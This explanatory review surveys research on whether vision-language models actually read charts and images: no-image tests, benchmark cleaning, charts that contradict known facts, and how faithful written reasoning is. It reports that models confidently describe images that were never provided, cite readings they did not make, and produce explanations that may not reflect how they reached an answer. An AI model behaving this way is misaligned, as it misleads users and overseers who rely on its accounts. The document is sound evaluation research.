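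The response misreads two values badly and gives a wrong answer, but its F1 is 0.857. Each of the six reference steps matches one of the response's eight steps, so recall is 1 and precision is 6/8 = 0.75. Six reference steps can match at most six of the eight, so precision could not have been higher even with every number right. Barrios and Jin nevertheless attribute the lost precision to the two misread numbers. The program detects that the model stated an average and a value for 2007, but doesn't check whether they are true.

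Sound reasoning can also score badly. In another example, a model correctly compares the shaded areas of three squares in six steps. The reference solution has 31 steps, so recall is 0.194 and F1 is 0.324, well below the score of the misread savings chart. CRYSTAL's scores measure how much of a reference solution a model wrote out, so they can't be used as a rate of misreadings.

The matching is also loose. A person reviewed 100 pairs of steps, chosen to include many difficult ones, and rejected 16 of the 53 pairs that the program had accepted. A sentence that gives a bar's value as 80 million has very similar wording to one that gives it as 84 million, but for chart questions that difference is often the only one that matters.

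### Whether the text produced the answer

Even a perfect marker can mark only the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The Arizona State experiment described earlier is one reason to doubt that it does. Yeadon and colleagues cite another, MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark that planted cues to the answer in the prompt. Written reasoning was less informative when the cue mainly affected the final answer than when an additional condition also shaped the intermediate steps.

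In the CRYSTAL paper, Barrios and Jin report some indirect evidence from training a small Qwen model with several reward schemes. Under one that added up points for the answer and for the steps, accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.9% while the explanations got thinner, with F1 falling from 0.480 to 0.426. Under another, which tied the reward for the steps to a correct answer, the explanations became much fuller, with F1 rising to 0.633, but accuracy rose only to 41.4%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the answer simply follows from the written steps, though they don't show that any particular explanation was false.

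Some evidence points the other way. Nyandwi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a text model, and could detect several of the behaviors that GPT-4o had labelled in the model's writing, so the text has some connection with what happens inside the model. But the labels describe habits such as self-correction, which are much easier to detect than whether a model actually used 84 and 59 to get 25.

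This doubt means the measured rates could overstate or understate how often misreadings produce correct answers. A response with no visible error may present recalled facts as readings, which marking would miss. A response with a visible error may come from a model that had the right information internally but described it badly, and the findings of Tartaglini and colleagues make this plausible. The 29.0% is the share of correct answers whose text contains a false description of the image. The share that a misreading produced could be higher or lower.

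That share still matters to users, because they read the text. An analyst who asks for the difference between two bars may also copy their heights into a spreadsheet, where a false height does the same damage however the model arrived at the difference. Marking can also show whether the written argument supports the answer. If the text gives 80 and 55 million for bars at 84 and 59 million, it gives the reader no good reason to believe that the difference is 25 million, even though that is correct.

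A second check is to ask about the image separately, as Kanade and Ganu did. For each IQ diagram, they wrote a simple question about its contents, such as how many triangles it shows, and gave it to the models separately from the puzzle. In several cases, a model solved the puzzle but got the simple question wrong. For a bar chart, a user can start a new conversation and ask only for the height of Italy's bar. If the model answers 55 million when the bar reaches 59 million, its reading of the chart is unreliable, even if its earlier explanation looked sound. A correct answer is weaker evidence when the populations are well known, because the model may have recalled the figure instead of reading it from the chart.

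## Chart questions answered with the chart removed

The no-image test asks the same question with the chart removed and doesn't rely on a model's written reasoning. In *See or Recall*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with three sets of chart questions. VLAT, a test of how well people read charts, has 53 multiple-choice questions about 12 charts. VILA has 1,103 multiple-choice questions about 108 charts. The 1,250 questions from ChartQA are short-answer.

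| Question set | Right with the chart | Right only with the chart | Right either way | "Either way" as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAT | 67.9% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 47% |
| VILA | 67.8% | 21.2% | 46.6% | 69% |
| ChartQA | 84.5% | 68.5% | 16.0% | 19% |

The shares are highest on the two multiple-choice sets, where a guess can succeed. But GPT-4o also answered about 200 ChartQA questions correctly from the question alone.

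### Telling recall from reading

A model that answers without the chart may know the fact, or it may find the answer in the options. To distinguish between these, Li and colleagues also removed the context, meaning any name, year or product that could help the model recall the fact. One VLAT question is which website had the most unique visitors in 2010, and the options are Facebook, Amazon, Bing and Google. In the version without context, the question is which item has the largest portion, and the options are D1, B1, A2 and A1. The researchers relabelled the chart to match.

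With two things to remove, there are four ways to ask each question. A decision tree takes them in order:

1. Ask with neither chart nor context. If the model is right, it has a bias towards that answer, and the question fails the check.
2. If it was wrong, ask with the context but no chart. If the model is now right, recall is enough, and the question fails.
3. If it was wrong again, ask with the chart but no context, and then with both. The question passes if the two results agree. If the model is right only with the context, recall helped. If it is right only without the context, recall got in the way. The question fails in both cases.

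A question that the model always gets wrong therefore passes, because recall made no difference to it. GPT-4o's answers vary from run to run, so Li and colleagues asked each VLAT question 30 times in each condition and put the four accuracy rates into what they call a sanity-check table. These are five of its rows:

| VLAT question | Chart and context | Chart only | Context only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
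| Line chart, item 2 | 100% | 96% | 0% | 3% |
| Treemap, item 1 (top website) | 100% | 43% | 100% | 30% |
| Line chart, item 3 (oil price range) | 67% | 47% | 97% | 90% |
| Area chart, item 2 | 3% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| Bar chart, item 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% |

GPT-4o reads the line chart in the first row and appears to recall the top website. On the area chart, it goes from nearly always right without the names to nearly always wrong with them.

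When GPT-4o answered the oil question without the chart, it explained that oil had cost between about $37 and $61 a barrel in 2015, which looks like recall. But it was also right 90% of the time when the question didn't mention oil or 2015. One option, 37.04 to 60.95, covers exactly the range of two others put together, and GPT-4o gave this as its reason for choosing it. The options were therefore usually enough for it to answer correctly, although its earlier explanation cited the oil price.

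Across all of VLAT, accuracy was 57.6% with chart and context, 55.2% with only the chart, 42.7% with only the context and 37.4% with neither. The 67.9% figure comes from the separate first test. Li and colleagues conclude that most of the questions seem to rely on recall, but these averages suggest a smaller role. Without the chart, the context added only about 5 points. Most of the accuracy without the chart remained when the context was also removed and there was nothing to recall, so it must come from the options, the wording and luck. The average may hide larger effects in both directions, as on the website and area-chart questions.

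Some charts can't be stripped of context. On a map of the United States, for example, Texas is recognizable by its shape without a label.

### Answers about images that never arrived

Newer models also describe the missing image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the images or mentioning that they were missing. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported exactly 98 people in a crowd it had not been shown. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

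When told to rely on the visual evidence, the models more often answered as if they could see the missing image, and most produced these mirages 90–100% of the time. Someone whose chart fails to upload may therefore get a plausible number instead of an error message. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) removed the images from 1,116 science questions and found that 28 models pointed out the missing image in only 9.2% of their attempts. Their accuracy fell from 35.5% to 21.0% without the images.

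Asadi and colleagues then measured how much accuracy survives on six established benchmarks. Their mirage score is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The four models tested had average mirage scores of 70–80%. Part of this is chance, which the score doesn't subtract. On VQA-RAD, a benchmark of yes/no questions about medical scans, a model that gets 70% right with the scans would get a mirage score of 71% (50/70) by guessing at random without them.

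The paper also reports that accuracy without images was always larger than the gain from adding them. Its own counts for Gemini 3 Pro seem to contradict this. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the model correctly answered 335 of 1,042 questions without images (32.1%) and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, it scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them.

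MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions from 30 academic subjects, is the closest of the six benchmarks to a chart test, though none is about charts. It is a harder version of MMMU, which includes tasks such as reading unit costs from an accounting table. The other five benchmarks cover microscopy, medical images and video. On MMMU-Pro's 1,730 four-option questions, three of the models scored 68–81% with images and 45–50% without them, compared with 25% for random guessing.

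Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that a model responding as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess, though they say this is an inference. The instruction may also just make the model more cautious. In either case, mentioning the missing image in the prompt for a no-image test may make a question set look less answerable than it is.

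### Where the right answers come from

Recall is easiest to isolate when questions have no answer options. On a sample of 50 ChartQA questions, GPT-4o got seven (14%) right without the chart. When Li and colleagues also removed the names and dates from the questions, it got none right. The seven correct answers therefore depended on the names and dates, probably because GPT-4o used them to recall the facts.

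VILA's charts use random data, so there are no real figures to recall, yet GPT-4o got nearly half of the questions right with or without the chart. Many questions asked what a chart was about, and their wording gave away the answer. Once Li and colleagues left these out, GPT-4o correctly answered 34% of a sample of 50 without the chart, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. *Charts Are Beyond Pixels* (2026) found a similar weakness in a set of 727 chart questions. Without the charts, seven models scored 10 to 26 points lower overall, but they still got 78–92% right on questions about the function of a chart's layers.

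Answer options can reveal the answer on their own, as they did in the oil question. *MedQA-MM* (2026) measures this for medical images by giving models the options alone, the options with the question, the options with the image, and then all three. Adding the question to the options brought large gains, which means many items were partly solvable without the image.

Test items seen in training are harder to identify, since a model gives the same answer whether it memorized the item or the underlying fact. Asadi and colleagues found one hint of memorization. Without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better when the prompt named the benchmark than when it didn't. But a model can also learn the patterns in a question set without having seen the test items. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test, it beat the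 leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorized the test.

Chi, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, tried to put a size on three of these shortcuts. They tested 15 open models on 1,500 Wikipedia diagrams, of which 450 were bar, line or pie charts. Each shortcut has its own comparison:

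- For visual memorization, they redrew each diagram as a plain network of the facts it contains. The models did about 2 points better on the originals, which they may have seen in training.
- For knowledge recall, they compared questions about what a diagram shows with questions that draw more on background knowledge. The models did about 5 points better on the knowledge questions, although these should have been harder.
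- For superficial clues, they replaced the diagram with a blank image. They put this effect at about 15% and named it after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

The ranking is plausible, but the sizes are rough, because the redrawn networks may just be harder to read and the knowledge questions may just be easier. The three figures also can't be added up, because each compares different things. In the paper's example of a superficial clue, a model without the graph was asked which color represented the television channel ITV4. It correctly chose teal, reasoning that the color would be distinct from the others, but with four options that could easily be luck.

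### How much different benchmarks depend on the image

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reasoning*, compared nine benchmarks using eight open models. Their measure is

visual dependence = (A − b)/A,

where A is accuracy with the image and b is accuracy without it. This equals 1 minus the mirage score. Averages over the eight models ranged widely:

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Visual dependence |
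|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench (counting objects in photos) | 78.6% | 9.5% | 87.9% |
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 66.0% | 16.9% | 74.4% |
| CLEVR (scenes of geometric shapes) | 88.8% | 38.2% | 57.0% |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 46.5% | 42.7% | 8.3% |

Benchmarks built around charts and infographics tend to have some of the highest visual dependence. GPT-4o's results on ChartQA give a visual dependence of about 81%. *HakushoBench* (2026), which uses charts and tables from Japanese government white papers, reports scores of 42.6% with the image and 6.1% without it for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, a visual dependence of about 86%. The low blind scores that Singla and colleagues reported fit this pattern. Of their 540 images, 120 are charts or other graphics, and with the images the same models got 40–69% of the original questions right. The very high blind scores come mostly from multiple-choice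 exams and medical questions, so they are weak evidence about requests to read a number from an unfamiliar chart.

Visual dependence also varies between models. On MMMU, it was 19–21% for the three Qwen3-VL models but negative for all three InternVL3.5 models, which did better without the images.

Visual dependence is a net figure, although Fu and colleagues describe it as the fraction of correct answers that required the image. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right with the image and 50 without, for a visual dependence of 17%. The image may have corrected 10 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or it may have corrected 30 and spoiled 20. In the second case, half of the 60 right answers needed the image. Telling these cases apart requires a question-by-question comparison, like the one Li and colleagues made.

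High visual dependence doesn't mean that a model can read bars. HakushoBench replaced each image with the text printed on it, and the model still scored 28.2%, about two thirds of its accuracy with the image. When a chart prints a number above every bar, a model may need the image to answer but never have to judge a bar's height.

### What the no-image test can bound

A model that knows the populations of Germany and Italy will say they differ by "25 million" without the chart, but it may still read both bars when the chart is there. Li and colleagues also note that a model that can recall an answer didn't necessarily do so when it had the chart.

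In their table, GPT-4o always answered the second bar-chart item correctly when given either the chart without names or the names without the chart. Either was enough, so the table doesn't show which one it used when it had both. The decision tree tests the blind conditions first, so it fails such a question even though GPT-4o can clearly read the chart.

GPT-4o answered the oil question correctly 97% of the time without the chart and 67% of the time with it. This drop shows that the chart influenced its answers, even though it could usually answer correctly without it.

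The test puts an upper limit on the share of correct answers that the question text can account for. If a model answers a fraction x of all questions correctly both with and without the image, and its accuracy with the image is A, the limit is x/A. For GPT-4o, that is 19% on ChartQA, 47% on VLAT and 69% on VILA. The true share could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

This ceiling doesn't cover errors that cancel out, or recall triggered by the chart's title and labels. Without the chart, a model can only guess at a question such as "Which country is larger?", but once it reads the labels "China" and "South Korea", it can answer from memory without looking at the bars.

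*Seeing without Looking* shows something similar with photographs. Researchers asked a model whether a certain object was in a photo, and the correct answer was yes. The model gave "yes" an average probability of 93% with the original photo and 47% with no image. When the researchers replaced the object with a different one, the probability was still 60%, so the rest of the scene was enough to make "yes" the more likely answer. A model that fails a question without the image may therefore still not use the relevant part of the image when it has it.

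Luck also makes the ceiling less certain, because a single attempt without the image may succeed by chance. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered each question in a large training set ten times without the image. It was right at least once on 33.4% of the image questions but right all ten times on only 1.0%. Its right answers to the questions in between may come from partial knowledge, clues or luck.

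Users can run the test by asking the question in a new conversation without the chart. If the model gives the same number, they should check it against the bars, because the first answer may not have come from them. A different number is more reassuring because it means something in the chart affected the answer, but that might have been the title. Changing the chart's data, as the researchers in the next section do, is a more direct test.

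### Signs inside the models

A model's answers can't show whether it ignored an image, so in *Mirage Probes* (2026), Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues looked at internal activity. They asked two open models each question in five slightly different wordings, with and without the image. They labelled a response given with the image "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in very similar words without the image, and "non-mirage" if, without the image, the model said it couldn't answer.

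They then trained simple linear classifiers to predict the label from the model's activity while it had the image. On matched rewordings of the same question, classifiers using the main signal that passes from layer to layer were right 57–75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A classifier that saw only the words of the responses was right 45–67% of the time. The activity therefore seems to contain some information about the label that the words don't, though on some benchmarks the margin was only a few points.

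Classifiers did much better, scoring 71–97%, when they used the difference between the activity with the image and without it. These scores are less impressive because the label itself depends on how similar the responses with and without the image are.

Ben-Levi and colleagues think that two mechanisms are at work. In one, the model answers from the text and doesn't use visual information. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a\* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?" (Q₀):

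PHI = log p(a\* | Q) − log p(a\* | Q₀).

For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question made the right answer about 3.3 times as likely (assuming natural logarithms). On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely. Because mirage-like responses were also common on VQA-RAD, the researchers hypothesize that an imagined picture was involved, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

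The label shares the no-image test's weakness. The classifiers detect responses that the image hardly changed, so a model that reads Germany's and Italy's bars correctly can count as mirage-like if it would have given the same answer from memory.

### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning benchmarks instead of discarding them. In their procedure, B-Clean, each model being compared first answers every question without images. The researchers then delete every question that at least one model got right and test all the models on the rest, with images. Optionally, they also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and delete any remaining questions it can answer.

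With three models, this removed about three quarters of each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

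The MMMU-Pro row is good evidence that these models use images. None of the three could answer the remaining questions without the images, but with them they got 67–73% right. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, they scored close to the 20% expected from guessing.

It would be a mistake to read these scores as the models' true ability to see, because the deletion is not neutral. Lucky guesses alone would remove many questions. If m models guess independently among K options, at least one of them is right with probability

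1 − (1 − 1/K)^m.

With three models guessing on four-option questions, B-Clean would delete 58% of a sound benchmark. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 4,751 questions. The rule flagged 61.0% of the multiple-choice questions, while guessing alone would have flagged 69.9%. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a question is defective.

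The rule flagged 86.2% of the yes/no questions in that collection and, by subtraction, about 17% of the other open-ended ones. Deleting the flagged questions would therefore also change the mix, raising the share of those other open-ended questions from 41% to 62%. For charts, deletion would tend to remove questions about familiar data and keep questions about surprising data, on which prior knowledge is more likely to mislead. A lower score after deletion could mean that the old score included recalled answers, or that the remaining questions are harder.

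Cleaning also biases scores against the models that took part in it. Suppose a model reads 60% of the images correctly and otherwise repeats the answer it would have given blind, which is right one time in four. It scores 60% + 40% × 0.25 = 70% on the full benchmark. On the questions left after cleaning, all of its blind answers are wrong, so it scores 60%. An equally good model that wasn't part of the cleaning, and whose guesses are unrelated to the first model's, still scores 70%. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against comparing cleaned scores with those of outside models or treating them as absolute. The same effect can push a model's score below chance. This may have happened to GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA, where it scored 15.4%, although with 240 questions the margin of error is almost 5 points.

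Keeping the questions and publishing each model's answers with and without the image avoids these biases. Readers can then see which correct answers might have come from the text, and researchers can retest those questions with different data.

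## Charts that contradict well-known facts

Lee and colleagues drew a bubble chart of the planets in which bubble size represents diameter, but they swapped the values for Mars and Jupiter. Asked which of the two has the larger diameter, a model can answer "Mars", as the chart shows, or "Jupiter", which is true. With an accurate chart, the answer would be "Jupiter" whether the model read the chart or relied on what it already knew.

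The no-image test misses cases where a model recalls the answer only after seeing the chart's labels. A false chart keeps those labels and changes only the data, so the recalled answer won't match the chart.

### Right by the chart, right by the facts

Lee and colleagues judge every answer twice, once against the chart and once against the real world. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | Right by the facts | Wrong by the facts |
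|---|---|---|
| **Right by the chart** | Source ambiguity: "Jupiter" on an accurate chart | Visual override: "Mars" on the swapped chart |
| **Wrong by the chart** | Factual override: "Jupiter" on the swapped chart | Model failure: "Mars" on an accurate chart |

If the chart is accurate, the only possible outcomes are source ambiguity and model failure. Source ambiguity occurs when the model answers correctly, because it may have read the bubbles or relied on memory. Model failure occurs when it answers wrongly, which may be due to a misreading or a false memory.

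A bubble chart that falsely shows Mars as larger than Jupiter makes it possible to distinguish answers that match the chart ("Mars") from answers that match the facts ("Jupiter"). Calling the second answer "factual override" implies that the model read the bubbles correctly and rejected what they showed. It may have done so, but it may also have ignored the bubbles, or misread them and fallen back on what it knew.

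### What random data can and can't show

Before using false charts, Lee and colleagues gave 15 models two existing tests, VLAT and reVLAT. VLAT is the 53-question chart-reading test from the previous section, and its data mostly match the real world. The reVLAT test keeps the same types of chart and question but replaces the data with random values. The researchers asked each question with the answer options in 120 different orders so that a preference for the first option, for example, couldn't distort the scores. They ran both tests twice, asking once for only a letter and once for a step-by-step explanation before the letter.

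| Model | VLAT, letter only | reVLAT, letter only | VLAT, explained | reVLAT, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 93.3% | 98.8% | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.9% | 88.5% | 94.7% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 66.2% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.9% | 37.7% | 75.0% | 70.8% |

People average 65.5% on VLAT, so three of these models score higher than people even without explaining. GPT-5.5's drop of 14 points isn't necessarily the share of its VLAT answers that came from memory, because random data can lower a score in two ways. A model that misreads the chart can no longer get the right answer from memory, and a model that reads the chart correctly may still answer with the real-world value, which is now wrong.

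Suppose one model reads 70% of charts correctly and gets a third of the others right by recall or luck, so it scores 80% on VLAT. On reVLAT, which uses random data, recall and luck work for only 20% of the failed readings, and the model also abandons 14% of its correct readings for something it remembers, so it scores 66%. Another model could get the same two scores while reading only 58% of charts correctly, if it never abandons a correct reading and gets 52% of the others right on VLAT and 20% on reVLAT. The scores therefore don't show that the first model is much better at reading charts. Scores may also be lower on reVLAT because its charts are harder to read.

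A small drop can be misleading too, because it doesn't show that a model hardly uses prior knowledge. Grok 4.20 had the smallest drop of the 15 models, at only 0.2 points, yet it favored known facts on the false charts more than any other model did.

Random data also often don't contradict any well-known fact. For example, one reVLAT chart plots made-up heights against made-up weights, so a model has no memorized answer to give instead of reading the chart.

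### A false chart with two controls

Lee and colleagues built CVLAT, a set of 48 questions about charts that contradict widely known facts. They chose subjects such as economic indicators, political demographics and natural phenomena, and left out tasks that need no knowledge of the subject, such as spotting clusters. Each question offers the chart's answer, the true answer and "Omit" for a model that is unsure, and some add one or two wrong options. With 120 answer orders per question, each model completes 5,760 trials.

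A model that answers "Jupiter" may be unable to read bubble charts, and one that answers "Mars" may not know which planet is larger. Two controls, similar to those Li and colleagues used on VLAT, measure these abilities separately. The first replaces the names in the false chart with neutral placeholders to measure chart reading. The second asks the question without a chart to measure knowledge of the fact.

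The researchers combine the results into a reliance index that runs from −1 (always the known fact) to +1 (always the chart). They first apply a version of the correction for guessing to each rate. Then, for each question,

V = rate of the chart's answer / rate of the chart's answer with names removed,

F = rate of the known fact / rate of the known fact with no chart,

index = (V − F) / (V + F).

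Here is an invented result for the planet question, with five options and 120 trials per condition. Shown the swapped chart, the model answers "Mars" 60 times, "Jupiter" 42 times and something else 18 times. There are three other options, so the correction takes 18/3 = 6 from each count, which leaves 54 and 36. With the names removed, the model picks the larger bubble 96 times and another option 24 times. Four options are now wrong, so the corrected count is 96 − 24/4 = 90. Without a chart, it answers "Jupiter" all 120 times. Then

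V = 54/90 = 0.6,

F = 36/120 = 0.3,

index = (0.6 − 0.3) / (0.6 + 0.3) = +0.33.

Without the controls, the index would be (54 − 36)/(54 + 36) = +0.20. The controls raise it because the model recalls the fact perfectly but can't always read the chart, so some of its failures to answer "Mars" reflect poor reading rather than reliance on the fact.

A model's overall index is the average over all 48 questions. An index near zero can mean that a model divides its answers between chart and fact, but it can also mean that it often chose neither. The raw percentages are therefore worth reading alongside it:

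| | Chart's answer | Known fact | Neither | Chart's answer, names removed | Known fact, no chart | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.8% | 6.1% | 3.1% | 94.3% | 88.9% | +0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.4% | 13.7% | 6.9% | 91.7% | 83.2% | +0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0% | 38.3% | 12.7% | 75.3% | 84.7% | +0.25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.1% | 50.7% | 11.2% | 73.1% | 62.8% | −0.50 |
| Grok 4.20 | 17.5% | 57.8% | 24.8% | 35.8% | 57.6% | −0.59 |
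| People | 60.8% | 13.3% | 26.0% | – | – | +0.64 |

Adding the names to the chart reduced chart-following by about 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12 for Claude Opus 4.7, 26 for GPT-5.5 and 35 for Qwen3-VL-32B. The plotted data were identical, so these drops come from the names and whatever the models associated with them.

Grok 4.20, by contrast, chose the chart's answer only 35.8% of the time even without names, so poor chart reading explains much of its 17.5%. On average, it also gave the known fact almost exactly as often with a contradictory chart (57.8%) as with no chart (57.6%).

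Nine of the 15 models had a positive index and six had a negative one, but with 48 questions the margins of error are wide. Four models clearly favored the chart and five clearly favored the facts. The other six could lean either way, including GPT-5.5, whose interval ran from −0.01 to +0.50.

Three sizes of Qwen3-VL answered correctly without a chart equally often, about 63% of the time. When a chart contradicted the facts, the two larger models tended to follow the facts, while the smallest showed no clear tendency either way. Differences in factual knowledge therefore don't explain the models' different behavior.

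All 30 human participants leaned toward the chart. About a quarter of the time they chose neither the chart's answer nor the known fact, far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so they weren't especially good at reading the charts. But they rarely replaced the chart's answer with the known fact. Their average index isn't quite comparable with the models' because they didn't take the two controls.

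These results give reason to suspect that models also answer questions about ordinary charts from memory. GPT-5.5 gave the well-known fact in 38% of its answers even though the chart contradicted it. On accurate versions of the same charts, all of those answers would have matched the answer key. This doesn't show that 38% of its answers to accurate charts are not based on the chart, because a model that disregards an implausible chart may still read a plausible one carefully.

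### Telling the model to trust the chart

The question "Which planet has the larger diameter?" doesn't mention the chart, so a model might reasonably answer "Jupiter" because it took the question to be about the solar system. If so, a clear instruction to use the chart should fix the problem.

Lee and colleagues tested this by telling the models to treat the chart as true and ignore any conflict with prior knowledge. The index rose significantly for 12 of the 15 models. Claude Opus 4.7 went from +0.67 to +0.91, and Qwen3-VL-32B went from −0.50 to +0.60. Grok 4.20 also improved, but its index was still −0.26, meaning its answers still favored the facts over the chart. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed because it had almost no room to improve.

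The instruction to trust the chart had no detectable overall effect on GPT-5.5, whose index went from +0.25 to +0.19, well within the margin of error. On one question, however, it made the model much less likely to follow the chart. A bar chart of technology companies' quarterly revenue showed IBM ahead of Facebook in the second quarter, contrary to fact. GPT-5.5 followed the chart in 100% of trials with the names removed, 97% with the names and no special instruction, and only 29% when told to trust the chart. The paper doesn't explain why. Mentioning a conflict between the chart and known facts may have prompted the model to look for one. Since the average hardly changed, the instruction must have helped on some other questions.

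GPT-5.5 doesn't ignore instructions in general. When the researchers told it to prefer known facts over the chart, its index fell to −0.54. So misunderstanding the question can't fully explain its behavior.

The instruction to prefer facts had the opposite effect on Qwen3-VL-32B, which moved toward the chart, from −0.50 to +0.26. Its typical answer also grew from 7 tokens to 212, because it now began by describing the chart and reading values from it rather than giving just a letter. Lee and colleagues suggest that the longer answer brought out visual evidence that the short one had skipped, but caution that their data don't prove this.

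### Does more reasoning help?

The main results may make current models look worse than they are in normal use, if writing about a chart helps a model use it. Lee and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, to keep the answers reproducible, and asked for only a letter on the false charts. Asking GPT-5.5 to explain first raised its score on random data from 66.2% to 88.0%, but they didn't try that prompt on the false charts.

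The lowest setting also differed between models. GPT-5.5 and the Claude models ran with reasoning off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro ran on "low", which may explain some of Gemini's lead over GPT-5.5. But Claude Opus 4.7 followed the chart in 79.4% of answers with no reasoning, so reasoning isn't essential.

Another VLAT test suggests that the setup matters a lot. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (2026), the older GPT-5.2 scored 91.1%, 11 points above GPT-5.5's letter-only score in the study by Lee and colleagues.

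The closest later test of reasoning uses altered pictures of familiar things instead of charts. For *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited 554 images to give their subjects an unusual number of parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. With reasoning off, 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. In about three quarters of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number, such as two ears for a rabbit.

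Alzahrani and colleagues then turned on reasoning for four open models, with up to 16,384 tokens each. Accuracy on the altered images rose by an average of 3.8 points. Warning all 16 models that some images were altered, and telling them to count only what they saw, raised accuracy by 4.3 points. In both cases, accuracy remained well below that of people. The four reasoning models were fairly small, so larger ones might gain more from reasoning.

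Other results point the same way:

- *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that reasoning models also miscounted altered versions of familiar things, and that beyond a certain length, more reasoning went with lower accuracy. Harder images may simply have prompted longer reasoning.
- In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026), reasoning helped a Qwen3 model preserve fine visual detail. But adding true text to abnormal images still cost the model 13.6 points.
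- Garre, Mutty and colleagues (2026), in *Chartography*, tested models on 100 difficult charts from professional work. A higher reasoning setting improved 11 of 12 models, by a median of 4.5 points across the 12. The charts didn't contradict known facts, so this measures better reading, not greater trust in the chart.

Giving the model a better view also has mixed effects. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing What Is Actually There* that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on normal images to 46.7% on altered ones. Crops and enlarged views of the altered part helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but did little for several open models and made some worse. The study's prompts mentioned the usual appearance before asking the question, which made the test harder than an ordinary request.

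Models sometimes give the expected answer even when the relevant part of the image is in plain view. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) describes experiments in which a model was given text that contradicted a known fact about a person, building or artwork, and the prompt either named the subject or showed a picture of it. When asked which country a building is in, Gemma 3 12B gave the remembered answer 2% of the time if the prompt named the building and 83% if it showed the building. For people's birth years, naming or showing the person made no difference. The paper proposes that the model recognizes a pictured subject too late in its processing for the contradictory text to suppress the remembered fact. Chart labels are words inside a picture, so it isn't clear which of the two cases they resemble.

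### When the chart is probably wrong

Someone who sees a chart with Mars larger than Jupiter should conclude that the chart is wrong. We have so far treated following the chart as the right behavior, but prior knowledge is also evidence, and it would be odd to want a model that discards it. Lee and colleagues suggest that models that favor known facts may be preferable where people might supply misleading charts, although they didn't test this.

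How much to trust a chart depends on how often charts like it are right and how reliable the model's memory is. Suppose that 95% of the charts an analyst receives are accurate, and that a model's memory of a company's revenue is right 60% of the time, because revenue changes. If the two disagree, exactly one of them is right and their errors are independent, then the odds in favor of the chart are

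(0.95 × 0.40) : (0.05 × 0.60) = 0.38 : 0.03,

or about 13 to 1. For the planets, the model's memory might be right 99.9% of the time. The odds are then

(0.95 × 0.001) : (0.05 × 0.999) = 0.00095 : 0.04995,

or about 53 to 1 against the chart. The analyst's charts are equally reliable in both cases, but the sensible conclusion is the opposite.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, develop this argument for language models that answer from supplied facts. They score a method by its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. If a share π of the sources is right, a method that always treats sources the same way scores

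S(π) = π × S(1) + (1 − π) × S(0),

where S(1) is its score on right sources and S(0) its score on wrong ones. For example, a method that scores +70 on right sources and −70 on wrong ones gets +56 when 90% of the sources are right and −35 when only 25% are. A method that relies on memory loses less when the sources are bad and gains less when they are good. No fixed rule is best everywhere, so a system needs an estimate of π.

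Pham Van and Tran also show that the strength of a disagreement doesn't reveal which side is wrong. A chart showing doubled revenue may contain a typo or report the quarter's most important news, and the figure will be equally unexpected to the model in either case.

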